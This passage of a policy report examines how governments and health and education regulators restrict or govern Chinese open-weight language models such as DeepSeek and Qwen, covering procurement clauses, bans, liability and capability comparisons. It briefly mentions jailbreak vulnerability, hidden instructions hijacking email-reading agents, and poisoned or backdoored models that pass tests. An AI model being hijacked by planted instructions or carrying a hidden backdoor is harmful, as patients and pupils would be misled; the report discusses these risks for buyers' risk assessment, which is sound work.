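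### The GSA clause and the origin of open models

The General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause took effect on 19 October, the day before the DeepSeek order appeared. It covers language models in general rather than one company. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause would cover a note-taking tool for a veterans' hospital, but not a building contractor's use of a chatbot to draft its own emails.

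The clause includes requirements on a model's origin, ownership, legal jurisdiction and foreign control. Fully open models are exempt from the foreign-control requirement, but the main Chinese models don't qualify because they are only open-weight. A Chinese developer could apparently gain the exemption by publishing its data and code.

GSA also created a category called an "Open-LLM component", meaning free and open-source software, in source code form, that anyone may use, study, change and redistribute. A serving program such as vLLM easily fits this definition. Model weights with an open licence but secret training data are a less clear case, because they are available to everyone but are not source code in the ordinary sense.

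The category matters when a product passes through several suppliers. The main contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the model, but it does not have to pass on the origin and foreign-control terms for Open-LLM components or fully open models. If a subcontractor argues that its Qwen weights are an Open-LLM component, the main contractor may have no contractual right to ask where they came from. A careful contractor would add that right to every subcontract.

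GSA's clause requires contractors to report a material violation within 72 hours, and it overrides any conflicting terms a user accepts by clicking a button. The wording may still change because GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its normal rules. Will reports that agencies can use such deviations before formal rulemaking.

GSA planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of contracts with prices already agreed. States, public universities and school districts can also buy technology from this catalogue. However, GSA wrote the clause to protect federal data, so it may not cover pupils' records, and a school district would need its own contract terms.

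### The military, the intelligence agencies and the states

Congress restricted DeepSeek in the defence authorisation law of December 2025. A section reproduced in AGORA's *Prohibition on Use of DeepSeek on Intelligence Community Systems* requires the Director of National Intelligence to have any "covered application" removed from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors operate. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes a Senate bill that defines the same term as the DeepSeek application or a successor application or service from High Flyer, the investment firm behind the company. The word "application" describes DeepSeek's chatbot better than it describes a file of model weights.

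The law's provision on the Pentagon is broader. It covers artificial intelligence that DeepSeek or High Flyer developed, regardless of who hosts it. A military hospital such as Walter Reed therefore cannot avoid the provision by running the weights itself. Contractors also cannot use such a model in their work for the Pentagon, which could affect a university laboratory with a military research contract.

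Texas, New York and Virginia acted even earlier, restricting DeepSeek on state devices within two weeks of each other in early 2025. Virginia's order applies to executive branch agencies and covers state-owned or leased devices and state networks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) adds that the order bars people from using DeepSeek over state wireless networks. A patient who opened the app on a state-run clinic's wifi would be breaking the rule.

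Virginia bars people from downloading or using "DeepSeek's AI" on state equipment, which would naturally include downloaded weights. Two of the three flaws the state mentions, vulnerability to jailbreaks and failure to block harmful prompts, also come with the weights. The third, unencrypted transmission, is a problem with the app. So there is a stronger case that the Virginia order covers a self-hosted copy than that the federal one does, even though the Virginia order is older and gives much less detail about suppliers.

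State bans affect public universities more often than schools. Texas applies its list of prohibited technologies to its public universities. In other states, whether a ban covers a university depends on whether the order counts it as a state agency. School districts are usually separate local bodies, so an order addressed to state agencies does not normally cover them. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills in 2025 to ban DeepSeek and other Chinese models from state devices, and the Kansas bill became law that spring.

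### Australia, Taiwan, South Korea and Europe

In February 2025, Australia's Home Affairs department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from government systems. The department was worried, as in the 5G decision, that a foreign government could give the company extrajudicial directions, in this case about the data it collects. "Products" could include downloaded weights. The order does not cover Australia's public hospitals and schools, which the states run, but several states adopted similar bans for their own departments.

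Taiwan's restrictions affect education most directly. In January 2025 its Ministry of Digital Affairs told central and local government bodies, public schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek. It cited cross-border data transmission and leaks, which suggests it had the hosted service in mind. However, Taiwan had already restricted Chinese information technology across the public sector, so a public school there should assume that self-hosted weights are barred too.

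South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of concerns about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times. Blocking the website does not affect a model running on an organization's own servers.

Europe has no common ban. Italy's order stops two DeepSeek companies from processing the data of people in Italy but does not restrict the model weights. In July 2025 the Czech government barred the state administration from using DeepSeek's products, and its cybersecurity agency issued a warning, which larger hospitals must consider in their risk assessments. The warning distinguishes the risks of the weights from those of the service by exempting open-source DeepSeek models that run locally without contacting the company's servers, provided their code is open to inspection.

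Britain does not appear to have issued a comparable order. Its Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers put a supplier on a debarment list on national security grounds, and NHS trusts would have to consider that listing when awarding contracts. But a trust that downloaded a model's weights for free would not be awarding the developer a contract, so listing DeepSeek might not stop trusts from using its models.

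| Rule | Does it bar the app or hosted service? | Does it bar the company as a supplier? | Does it bar self-hosted weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order for civilian agencies | Yes | Yes, and its affiliates | Almost certainly; some derivatives are unclear |
| US law of December 2025, intelligence agencies | Yes, on national security systems | Not in general | Unclear |
| US law of December 2025, Pentagon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
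| GSA clause | Depends on origin and foreign control | Names no company | Depends on origin and foreign control; fully open models are exempt from the latter |
| Virginia | Yes, on state devices and networks | No | Probably, on state equipment |
| Texas and New York | Yes, on state devices | No | Unclear |
| Australia, federal bodies | Yes | Yes, for use on government systems | Probably |
| Taiwan, public sector | Yes | Yes, for public use | Probably |
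| South Korea | Yes, on government computers | No | No |
| Italy | Yes, by stopping data processing | Only as a processor of personal data | No |
| Czech Republic, state administration | Yes | Yes, for its own products and services | Not if local, isolated and open to inspection |

For a buyer, the type of institution matters as much as the wording.

| Rule | Veterans' hospital | Public university | School district | Private hospital with federal contracts | NHS trust |
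|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order for civilian agencies | Yes | Only in federal contract work | Only in federal contract work, which is rare | Only in federal contract work | No |
| US law of December 2025 | No | Only in military or intelligence contract work | No, in ordinary cases | Only in military or intelligence contract work | No |
| GSA clause | Yes, when buying under a contract that includes it | Only if it supplies AI to the government | Not for its own data | Only if it supplies AI to the government | No |
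| US state bans | No | Often | Rarely | Only on state equipment or networks | No |
| Rules in Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Italy and the Czech Republic | No | No | No | No | No |

The last row concerns American and British institutions. A public school in Taipei or a large hospital in Prague would have a different answer.

### China's reply

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded on the day of publication, saying that China opposed stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology, and would protect the rights of Chinese companies. She did not announce a specific countermeasure. China had used much the same language about the EU's planned rules on telecom suppliers.

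Two weeks later, *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (李, 2026), in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, discussed the cost under a headline about American start-ups "picking up the bill". The concern has some merit, because a start-up that sells to federal agencies may have to replace its model and repeat its tests. DHS published no estimate of that cost. Start-ups with only private customers can keep using their current models.

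In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models internationally. Brand and Lambert think the reaction was overblown because open-source releases would be approved automatically. However, the ministry could later withdraw automatic approval.

### The same powers against an American company

The US government can also remove an American developer's models from its systems. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The executive branch then identified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk and began a six-month phase-out of Claude, as National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported in March. The government had not publicly issued a FASCSA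 exclusion order against the company by then.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the decision relied on a broad reading of FASCSA and could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Hospitals and other buyers could then have less warning that the government was about to exclude a model's developer.

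DHS is worried about what the Chinese government could make DeepSeek do, whereas Anthropic's dispute was with its own government over how the military could use its product. But companies can challenge FASCSA exclusion orders in the same court, and a broad reading of the act is likely to make it harder for DeepSeek, or a supplier covered by the phrase about "implementations", to win.

If a public hospital's own government orders a model's removal, the hospital has to find a replacement, even if it holds the weights and runs the model itself.

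## What do health and education authorities require of a buyer?

Health and education authorities mostly require a buyer to protect personal data, test an AI tool before using it and keep checking it afterwards. Few tell buyers to find out which base model a product uses, and their rules rarely mention the country the model came from. A hospital not covered by the government bans can therefore follow its sector's rules without learning that its note-taking tool runs on Qwen.

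### Scribes in English clinics

NHS England's most detailed AI guidance covers ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note or letter. Version 3 of *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires safety work from both the supplier and the trust buying the product. The supplier writes a safety case under the DCB0129 standard, explaining how the product could harm patients and what the supplier has done to reduce the risk. The trust writes its own safety case under DCB0160 for how its clinics will use the product, and completes a data protection impact assessment. Clinicians must approve each note before anyone acts on it, and the trust must collect its own monitoring data as well as the supplier's.

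Suppose a trust buys an AI scribe that a British company built on a fine-tuned Qwen model. NHS England tells the trust to find out where the data goes and which third parties handle it, so the trust should learn if recordings reach Alibaba. But if the company runs the weights on a UK server, the trust could complete all the paperwork without learning that the scribe uses Qwen.

The safety work could still reveal which base model a product uses, but only if the clinical safety officer thinks to ask. NHS England warns that attackers can use hidden instructions to extract personal data from a language model, and that models on a trust's own premises also carry risks. An officer who acted on this warning would ask for tests of whether such instructions can hijack the model, and would need the model's name and version to know whether a published result applied.

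NHS England keeps a registry of AI scribe suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves and NHS England only checks that their submissions are complete. Trusts can run a pilot for up to four months, but the supplier must still meet the standards. Some organisations seem to have gone ahead with projects that did not meet them, since HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* reports that NHS England warned trusts and GPs against "non-compliant" AI.

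Separate data rules followed in April. According to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026), patients do not have to give explicit consent to a scribe used in their own care, but the trust must be open about using one. If a patient asks which company's model processed her consultation, the trust might be able to tell her only if it has already asked the supplier.

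### Patient data in American hospitals

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement with any company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. The company must then sign similar agreements with any subcontractors that handle the data. If a note-taking tool sends that data to DeepSeek's API, this chain of agreements has to include DeepSeek. If the hospital runs the model itself, the developer handles no patient data and needs no agreement, but a contractor who can read the server's logs does need one.

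The law firm Morgan Lewis warns that a generic agreement will often be inadequate for AI. Its *AI in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that the agreement describe the specific AI use, define where data may flow and limit what the vendor can do with that data afterwards. A hospital that followed this advice would discover a hidden connection to a developer's servers, but it might not learn where a model's weights came from if they stayed on the vendor's own machines.

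HIPAA does not prohibit sending patient data abroad, but since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give companies linked to China or five other countries access to sensitive data on large numbers of Americans. For health data, the threshold is more than 10,000 people in a year. A hospital that sent 2,000 letters a day to DeepSeek's service, each about a different patient, would cross it on the sixth day. The rule covers anonymised data too. It does not restrict downloading the model's weights.

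American hospitals have more guidance than law on the safety of the tool itself. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies, advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, whether they will validate it on local data and how they looked for bias. Hospitals should then monitor the tool more closely the more directly it affects decisions about patients, and arrange for vendors to tell them about model changes.

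The guidance covers tools that a hospital develops or buys, but it does not mention where a base model comes from. CHAI (2026) added eight playbooks in May, including one on managing third parties. In June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, described in Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026). The certification assesses how a hospital governs AI and does not certify products, so a certified hospital could still be using an unsuitable model.

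### Two documents that ask about the base model

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American health organisations, recommends in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) that hospitals obtain an AI bill of materials and a list of every third-party model in a product. It also suggests contract terms that require 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and let the hospital delay or reject them. These terms would cover a supplier's switch from Llama to Qwen halfway through a contract.

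The guide also includes 69 AI-specific questions for vendors. One covers third-party models, and another covers whether the product uses hosted services such as ChatGPT or Hugging Face. None covers which country a model's developer is in, although a more general question covers offshore storage and processing of data. A supplier could satisfy the guide by answering "Qwen3.8-27B, hosted in Ohio", though the hospital could then look up the model by name.

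CHAI's model card, a standard form for describing an AI product, also has a field for the names of foundation models. In its draft, CHAI (2024) tells developers to list any they used, with version numbers, and gives ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3 as examples. Many of the other fields cite a federal rule, but this one does not, which suggests that CHAI added it on its own initiative. The current form, the *Applied Model Card*, is online, along with completed cards that anyone can read.

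In January 2025, the federal HTI-1 rule took effect for AI sold through electronic health record companies. It requires 31 disclosures about each product, on subjects such as intended use, training data and validation, according to *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from Duke University's health innovation institute. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these requirements, so a hospital would be wise to write the disclosures it wants into its contract.

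### When a tool becomes a medical device

Medical device rules classify a tool by its purpose, whatever its base model, so a Qwen scribe and a GPT scribe with the same stated purpose would be classified the same way. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) determines that purpose from the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising. A scribe that only transcribes a consultation may fall outside the rules, while one that recommends a dose probably falls inside them.

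Rules based on a product's stated purpose can be hard to apply to a language model because a doctor can type a request that takes it beyond that purpose. NHS England expects suppliers to add safeguards against this. In July 2026 it wrote to trusts about new MHRA guidance on which ambient voice technology products count as medical devices (*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026).

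The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts with the software's purpose. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians from the device rules, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses scans does not qualify. The review condition is hard to apply to a language model, because it can always write a convincing reason for its advice, but that reason may have little to do with how it arrived at the advice.

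If a tool is a medical device, the regulator examines evidence that it works. That evidence may reveal a weak base model but probably not a backdoor, for the same reasons that random tests are poor at finding one. Makers of connected devices must also give the FDA a list of software components, including open-source ones. Congress wrote that requirement in 2022 with ordinary software in mind, and it does not specify whether model weights count as a component.

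The World Health Organization offers less to an individual buyer. Its January 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can process images or sound as well as text, contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and health providers. One is that governments require independent audits after release when health systems use a model on a large scale. These audits would help a hospital that cannot examine Qwen on its own, but only if a government pays for them. The WHO does not set a separate test for models from particular countries.

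### What schools and universities have to check

England's Department for Education has set more detailed requirements than most education ministries. Its *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, call for products to block harmful material throughout a conversation and in several languages, resist jailbreaks, and alert the school's safeguarding lead when a pupil may be at risk. Suppliers must test new versions or models before release. They must also explain where they process data and what safeguards apply outside the UK and EU.

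The supplier that deals with the school is responsible even for standards that someone further up the supply chain has to meet. This helps schools that don't know what a base model is. If an AI tutor gave a pupil advice on self-harm, the supplier could not excuse it by blaming DeepSeek. The standards apply to the whole product, and the department allows a separate safety layer, so a supplier could still use DeepSeek V4-Pro, which FAR.AI jailbroke almost every time, if it added filters that worked.

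The department does not ask suppliers to name the base model or its country of origin, and the standards do not deal directly with censorship. They prohibit products from misleading users, but this rule is in a section about manipulation, which gives examples such as flattery and false confidence. A supplier could read that section in good faith and still not test how its history tutor answers Chinese-language questions about Tiananmen Square.

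The Education Act 1996 requires state schools maintained by local authorities to take reasonable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come up. Other rules place similar duties on academies and private schools. Parliament had teachers and visiting speakers in mind, but a head teacher who gave every pupil an AI tutor that repeats one government's account of Xinjiang would have trouble arguing that the duty did not apply. The school would have to find out for itself whether the tutor did this.

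*Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), the Department for Education's training for staff, tells them always to follow the product standards. A teacher probably could not check most of these. She could spend half an hour trying to jailbreak an AI tutor, but she would have to take the supplier's word for how the supplier tests new versions.

The US has no equivalent set of national product standards. In July 2025 the Education Department told schools that they could spend federal grants on AI, for uses such as tutoring, as long as they followed existing law and kept educators in charge. The main student privacy law, FERPA, lets a school share pupils' records with a contractor that does work for it, if the school keeps direct control over how the contractor uses them. A school would struggle to claim that control over prompts it sent to DeepSeek, because the company's terms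 allow it to train on them. FERPA adds few requirements for a model that runs on the school district's own server.

Some universities have issued their own advice on DeepSeek. The University of Oxford's *DeepSeek AI* described R1 as probably the best free model for some tasks and encouraged people to try new tools, but urged extra caution with sensitive data. That advice was about the website, so it is of little use to a laboratory that runs the weights itself. Public universities in Texas, by contrast, must follow the state's ban.

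### The EU's rules for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act regulates uses of AI by how much harm they could do. In education, high-risk uses include deciding who is admitted, marking work and watching for cheating in exams. An adaptive tutor may also qualify if it assesses what pupils have learned and uses that to steer their lessons. High-risk uses in health include triaging emergency patients and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. AI in medical devices is generally high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval. A tool that only summarises letters for a doctor to check would not normally count as high-risk.

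The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including education and triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Buyers should check the consolidated law before putting either date into a multi-year contract.

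Once the duties apply, a hospital using a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using most of the listed systems. The duties are the same whether a system is built on Qwen or on an American or European model.

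The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep a technical file that explains how it used or modified other companies' pre-trained models. Regulators can demand this file, but the buyer has no automatic right to it. A hospital could ask for the relevant page in its tender, which should take the supplier no extra work if the file exists.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight developers based outside Europe, have had to publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The summary is much less detailed than the training data of a fully open model, so it would not help anyone find poisoned documents. But a hospital can check in a few minutes whether the developer has published one.

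### What the rules leave to the buyer

| Document | Data | Safety testing | Supplier disclosure | Model changes | Origin of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England, scribe guidance | Impact assessment, including storage and third parties | Safety cases from supplier and trust, then local audits | Safety case and evidence of accuracy | Check whether new functions alter the product's legal status | Not asked |
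| MHRA and FDA device rules | Mostly left to privacy law | Evidence for the stated purpose, if the tool is a device | Mainly to the regulator | Manufacturer assesses changes | No separate test |
| HIPAA | Agreements with companies that handle patient data | Security risk analysis only | Whatever the agreement requires | Review security as systems change | Not asked |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | HIPAA, plus limits on reuse | Vendor's results, local validation and monitoring | Test methods, known risks and bias | Notice from vendors, then further checks | Not asked |
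| Health Sector Coordinating Council | Location, retention and use in training | Trial in a test environment and study of likely attacks | AI bill of materials and third-party models | Advance notice and a right to refuse | Asks for the model, not its country |
| CHAI, draft model card | Types of data and who it represents | Results, with the kind of test used | Foundation models and versions | Update process | Asks for the model, not its country |
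| WHO | Privacy and data protection | Independent audits of large-scale uses | Published audits | Monitoring after release | No separate test |
| Department for Education | Place of processing and limits on training | Filters, jailbreak resistance and realistic trials | Purpose, evidence and safety policies | Supplier tests before release | Not asked |
| FERPA | School keeps direct control of records | None | Whatever the contract requires | None | Not asked |
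| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Suitable input data, and logs | Assessment before sale or use | Instructions to the buyer, technical file to regulators | New assessment after a substantial change | Base model in the technical file, no country test |

Privacy laws govern how data is handled, so they cover DeepSeek's own service quite well but do little about downloaded weights. Safety rules apply to the finished tool, which is reasonable for most purposes. A patient needs a letter to be right, and testing the letters a tool produces will catch an incompetent model from any country. But such testing is a poor way to catch a fault that appears only in Chinese, after a software update, or when someone sends a malicious email.

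General duties to assess risk partly fill the remaining gap. An English trust has to list the hazards of a product, and an American hospital has to analyse threats to electronic patient records. If the product is an agent that reads email, neither can do this properly without knowing which model it uses, because hijacking rates vary so much between models. After an incident, a buyer that never asked about the model would find it hard to justify this on the grounds that no form included the question.

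These duties do not specify what a buyer should do after learning which model a product uses. One trust could reject an AI scribe because it runs on Qwen while another accepts it with an extra test, and both could have complied with the guidance. A small school is also less likely than a large hospital group to have anyone who would recognise the name Qwen.

### Adoption in Chinese hospitals

Tien Yin Wong and colleagues wrote in JAMA in April 2025 that more than 300 hospitals in China had started using DeepSeek's models since January. Hospitals announced tools for diagnosis, record-keeping and answering patients' questions, many of them running on the hospitals' own servers.

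A count like this shows that installation is feasible and that many managers wanted it, but it does not measure how often doctors use the tools or whether patients do better. It also counts a hospital with a chatbot in its lobby the same as one that uses DeepSeek to suggest diagnoses. Wong and colleagues thought adoption was happening too fast. They worried about plausible but wrong answers, and about making hospitals responsible for security when they were not equipped for it.

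China's 2022 national rules on online consultations prohibit AI from standing in for a doctor or generating prescriptions automatically. Hunan province repeated the ban on automatic prescriptions in early 2025, as hospitals were rushing to install DeepSeek. A foreign hospital that cites China's experience as a precedent is citing a system in which doctors are still supposed to make these decisions.

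Published evaluations are more informative than the announcements, though they mostly use written cases. In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Sarah Sandmann and colleagues tested two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, on 125 patient cases, asking for diagnoses and treatments. The models did as well as GPT-4o, and sometimes better. In the same journal, Mickael Tordjman and colleagues reported that R1 answered 92% of US medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 95% for OpenAI's o1 and 83% for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the American open-weight alternative that a hospital could have downloaded at the time.

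These results make it difficult to argue that Chinese models are medically incompetent. They are weaker evidence of safety, because Alber's poisoned models also passed their exams. Exam questions also present all the relevant facts in one paragraph, while in a hospital record those facts may be spread over forty pages. The Chinese models tested are also well over a year old.

In a randomised experiment published in Critical Care in 2025, researchers gave 48 difficult intensive-care cases to 32 trainee doctors, half of whom could consult R1. Trainees working alone got the main diagnosis right in 27% of cases and took a median of 32 minutes per case. Those with R1 got it right in 58% and took a median of about 16 minutes. R1 by itself was right in 60% of cases.

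A rise from 13 correct cases to 28 is large enough to take seriously. But the trainees with R1 did no better than R1 alone, which suggests that they mostly accepted its answers and caught few of its mistakes. That is worrying for a hospital that relies mainly on doctors to check the output. The cases were also written reports of unusually hard illnesses, so the experiment could not show whether R1 improves patients' health or saves lives. It does support a careful trial in a teaching hospital.

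Outside China, most published medical studies of these models test them on exam questions, written cases or old records, and far fewer examine their use in routine care. Hospitals that unknowingly use a model derived from one of these could not report it, and would attribute any benefit or harm to the local supplier's product.

### Adoption in education, and what a trial should measure

Chinese universities adopted DeepSeek's models about as fast as the hospitals did. Zhejiang University built an assistant on the models in early 2025 and offered it to hundreds of other universities, while several other universities started courses about DeepSeek. These projects show that a university can host the models for many thousands of students, but not that the students learned more. Rigorous trials of Chinese open-weight tutors are hard to find.

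A trial with an American model shows why buyers should look at exam results as well as practice scores. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey either one of two mathematics tutors built on GPT-4 or no tutor. Students whose tutor was an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those with no tutor, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. The second tutor, which used teachers' notes to help it give hints, improved practice scores by 127% without significantly lowering exam scores.

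Both tutors used the same base model, so the difference in harm came from their design. There is little reason to expect tutors built on Qwen to be different. England's Department for Education seems to take a similar view, since it expects tutors to start with hints and withhold the full solution until the pupil has made a genuine attempt. A school comparing two mathematics products would probably learn more from testing pupils without AI at the end of a trial than from knowing which country the models came from. For modern history, it would also need to check the products' answers.

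### When a hospital adapts the model itself

Suppose a hospital trust's data team downloads Alibaba's Qwen model, fine-tunes it on old discharge letters and installs it on the wards to draft discharge summaries. One summary omits a penicillin allergy, a doctor signs it, and the patient is given penicillin and has a severe reaction. No company sold the trust a product, and Qwen's licence disclaims Alibaba's responsibility for faults.

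In England, the patient would normally bring a claim against the trust. NHS England calls liability for AI "complex and largely uncharted", but explains that a trust has a duty of care it cannot delegate, so liability may default to the trust if nobody else can be held responsible. The trust could then try to recover the money from the supplier of a commercial product, but with an open-weight model it has nobody to pursue, except perhaps a contractor that fine-tuned the model badly. The doctor who signed the letter may also have to answer to a professional regulator. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises staff that they remain professionally responsible for information a scribe collects for them.

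The trust also takes on the supplier's safety work, so it has to write the manufacturer's safety case under DCB0129 as well as its own under DCB0160, preferably with different people doing each. If the tool counts as a medical device, British rules are generally lighter when a trust makes it and uses it only for its own patients, because the trust has not put it on the market. Giving a copy to another hospital could change that, and a data team might do so without asking a lawyer.

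EU hospitals can make their own medical devices if they meet conditions that include having a quality management system and justifying in writing why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs. Under the AI Act, a hospital that turns a general model into an emergency triage system also becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so it must prepare the technical file and carry out the assessment that a company would otherwise have done. Fine-tuning a model to match the style of discharge letters would not normally have that effect.

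New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and will apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. They exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may protect a developer that gives its weights away. A company that builds those weights into a paid product is liable for defects anywhere in the product, including in the weights. An injured patient would therefore have a clearer claim if the hospital had bought a Qwen-based tool than if it had downloaded Qwen.

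US requirements are less settled. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, write that it is unclear who should set the rules for medical AI, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong. The Joint Commission expects a hospital to govern internally developed tools as well as purchased ones. The Health Sector Coordinating Council excludes internally developed tools from its guide and says they need a separate framework. Its questionnaire, the most thorough in the US, therefore does not cover cases where the hospital has no vendor to question, though the hospital's own data team could answer most of it.

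One of the guide's contract terms requires a vendor to destroy any patient data embedded in a model's weights when the contract ends. A hospital that has trained a model on its records should hold itself to the same standard, given the risk of membership inference. It should control copies of the weights as it does copies of the records, and delete old versions when it no longer needs them.

A school district that hosts its own AI tutor has a similar problem. The Department for Education's standards rely on a supplier to build the filters, alert the safeguarding lead and test new versions. If the district's IT manager downloads Qwen and adds a chat interface, these tasks become the manager's job. A technically capable district might manage them for a tool that only teachers use, but it would need someone to read the alerts for a tutor that children can use late at night.

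## What does a buyer gain or lose by choosing another model?

A hospital that wants a model to summarise letters loses little by avoiding Chinese developers, because Google, OpenAI and others offer open-weight models of a suitable size on equally generous terms. It loses more if it wants the strongest model it can run itself, because Chinese companies released most of those in 2026. The best closed American services are even more capable, but a hospital can lose access to them suddenly.

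### The choices in late 2026

Hardware rules out many models before a buyer considers anything else. The chip counts below cover only the weights, and serving many people at once takes more chips. The counts use two bytes per parameter for models of up to 70 billion parameters and one byte for Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4. OpenAI ships gpt-oss already compressed. An H200 is an Nvidia data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory.

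| Model | Developer | Chips to hold the weights | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba, China | One with 80 GB | More than 100 | Usually Apache 2.0 at this size |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 20 H200s | Many, including Chinese and English | Moonshot's own |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | One with 80 GB | Trained mostly on English | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google, US | One with 80 GB | More than 140 | Apache 2.0 |
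| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, US | One with 80 GB | English and a few others | Nvidia's own |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Eight H200s | Many, with a focus on European ones | Mistral's licences vary by release |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public universities | Two with 80 GB | More than 1,000 | Apache 2.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI, US | One with 80 GB | Mostly English | Apache 2.0 |

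Developers count the languages that went into a model's training, but that number doesn't show how well the model writes any of them. A health board in Wales would have to test letters written in Welsh whichever model it picked.

Apertus and Olmo are fully open, so an auditor can search their training data. But they are less capable than the leading open-weight models because they are smaller and older. Nvidia also publishes much of Nemotron's training data, but it relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train the family, so choosing Nemotron may do little to help a buyer avoid Chinese influence.

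Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December, is too new to have had outside security tests, so a buyer would have to run its own.

### Capability

In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek reported results level with those of models only two months old. The findings differ because CAISI also used tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private one that no developer could have trained for. In July CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

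The table combines scores from both evaluations.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91% | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing real software (public) | 75% | 74% | 73% | 87% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 42% | 44% | 41% | 61% | 78% |

The gap nearly disappears on science questions but is very wide on the private coding test. CAISI also combines its tests into a single scale, on which each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

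Few jobs in a hospital or school are that hard. None of these tests involves a discharge letter or helping a confused twelve-year-old, and a hospital would learn more from trying two or three models on its own letters. The gap matters more for an agent that has to carry out a long series of steps without losing track of the task.

Developers on both sides have released newer models since. In July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described Kimi K3 as a possible rival to the best American systems. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyberattacks, so it is little help in ranking the model for ordinary work.

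### Why CAISI found an American model cheaper

NIST announced in September 2025 that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Yet The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that some American companies have switched to Chinese models to save money, and GLM-5.2's list price per output token is less than a tenth of Claude Fable 5's.

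CAISI's finding and companies' reports of large savings can both be true. CAISI looked for an American model about as good as DeepSeek's and found a small, cheap one. Companies that report large savings have often switched from the most expensive model on the market to a more modest one. They might have saved as much by switching to a small American model.

Price per token is also a poor guide to price per task, because some models write far more tokens before they reach an answer. In tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, GLM-5.2 cost $0.47 per task and Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75. GLM-5.2 was therefore about a sixth of the price per task, although its list price is an eleventh of Claude Fable 5's. Kimi K3 cost $0.95 per task, slightly less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

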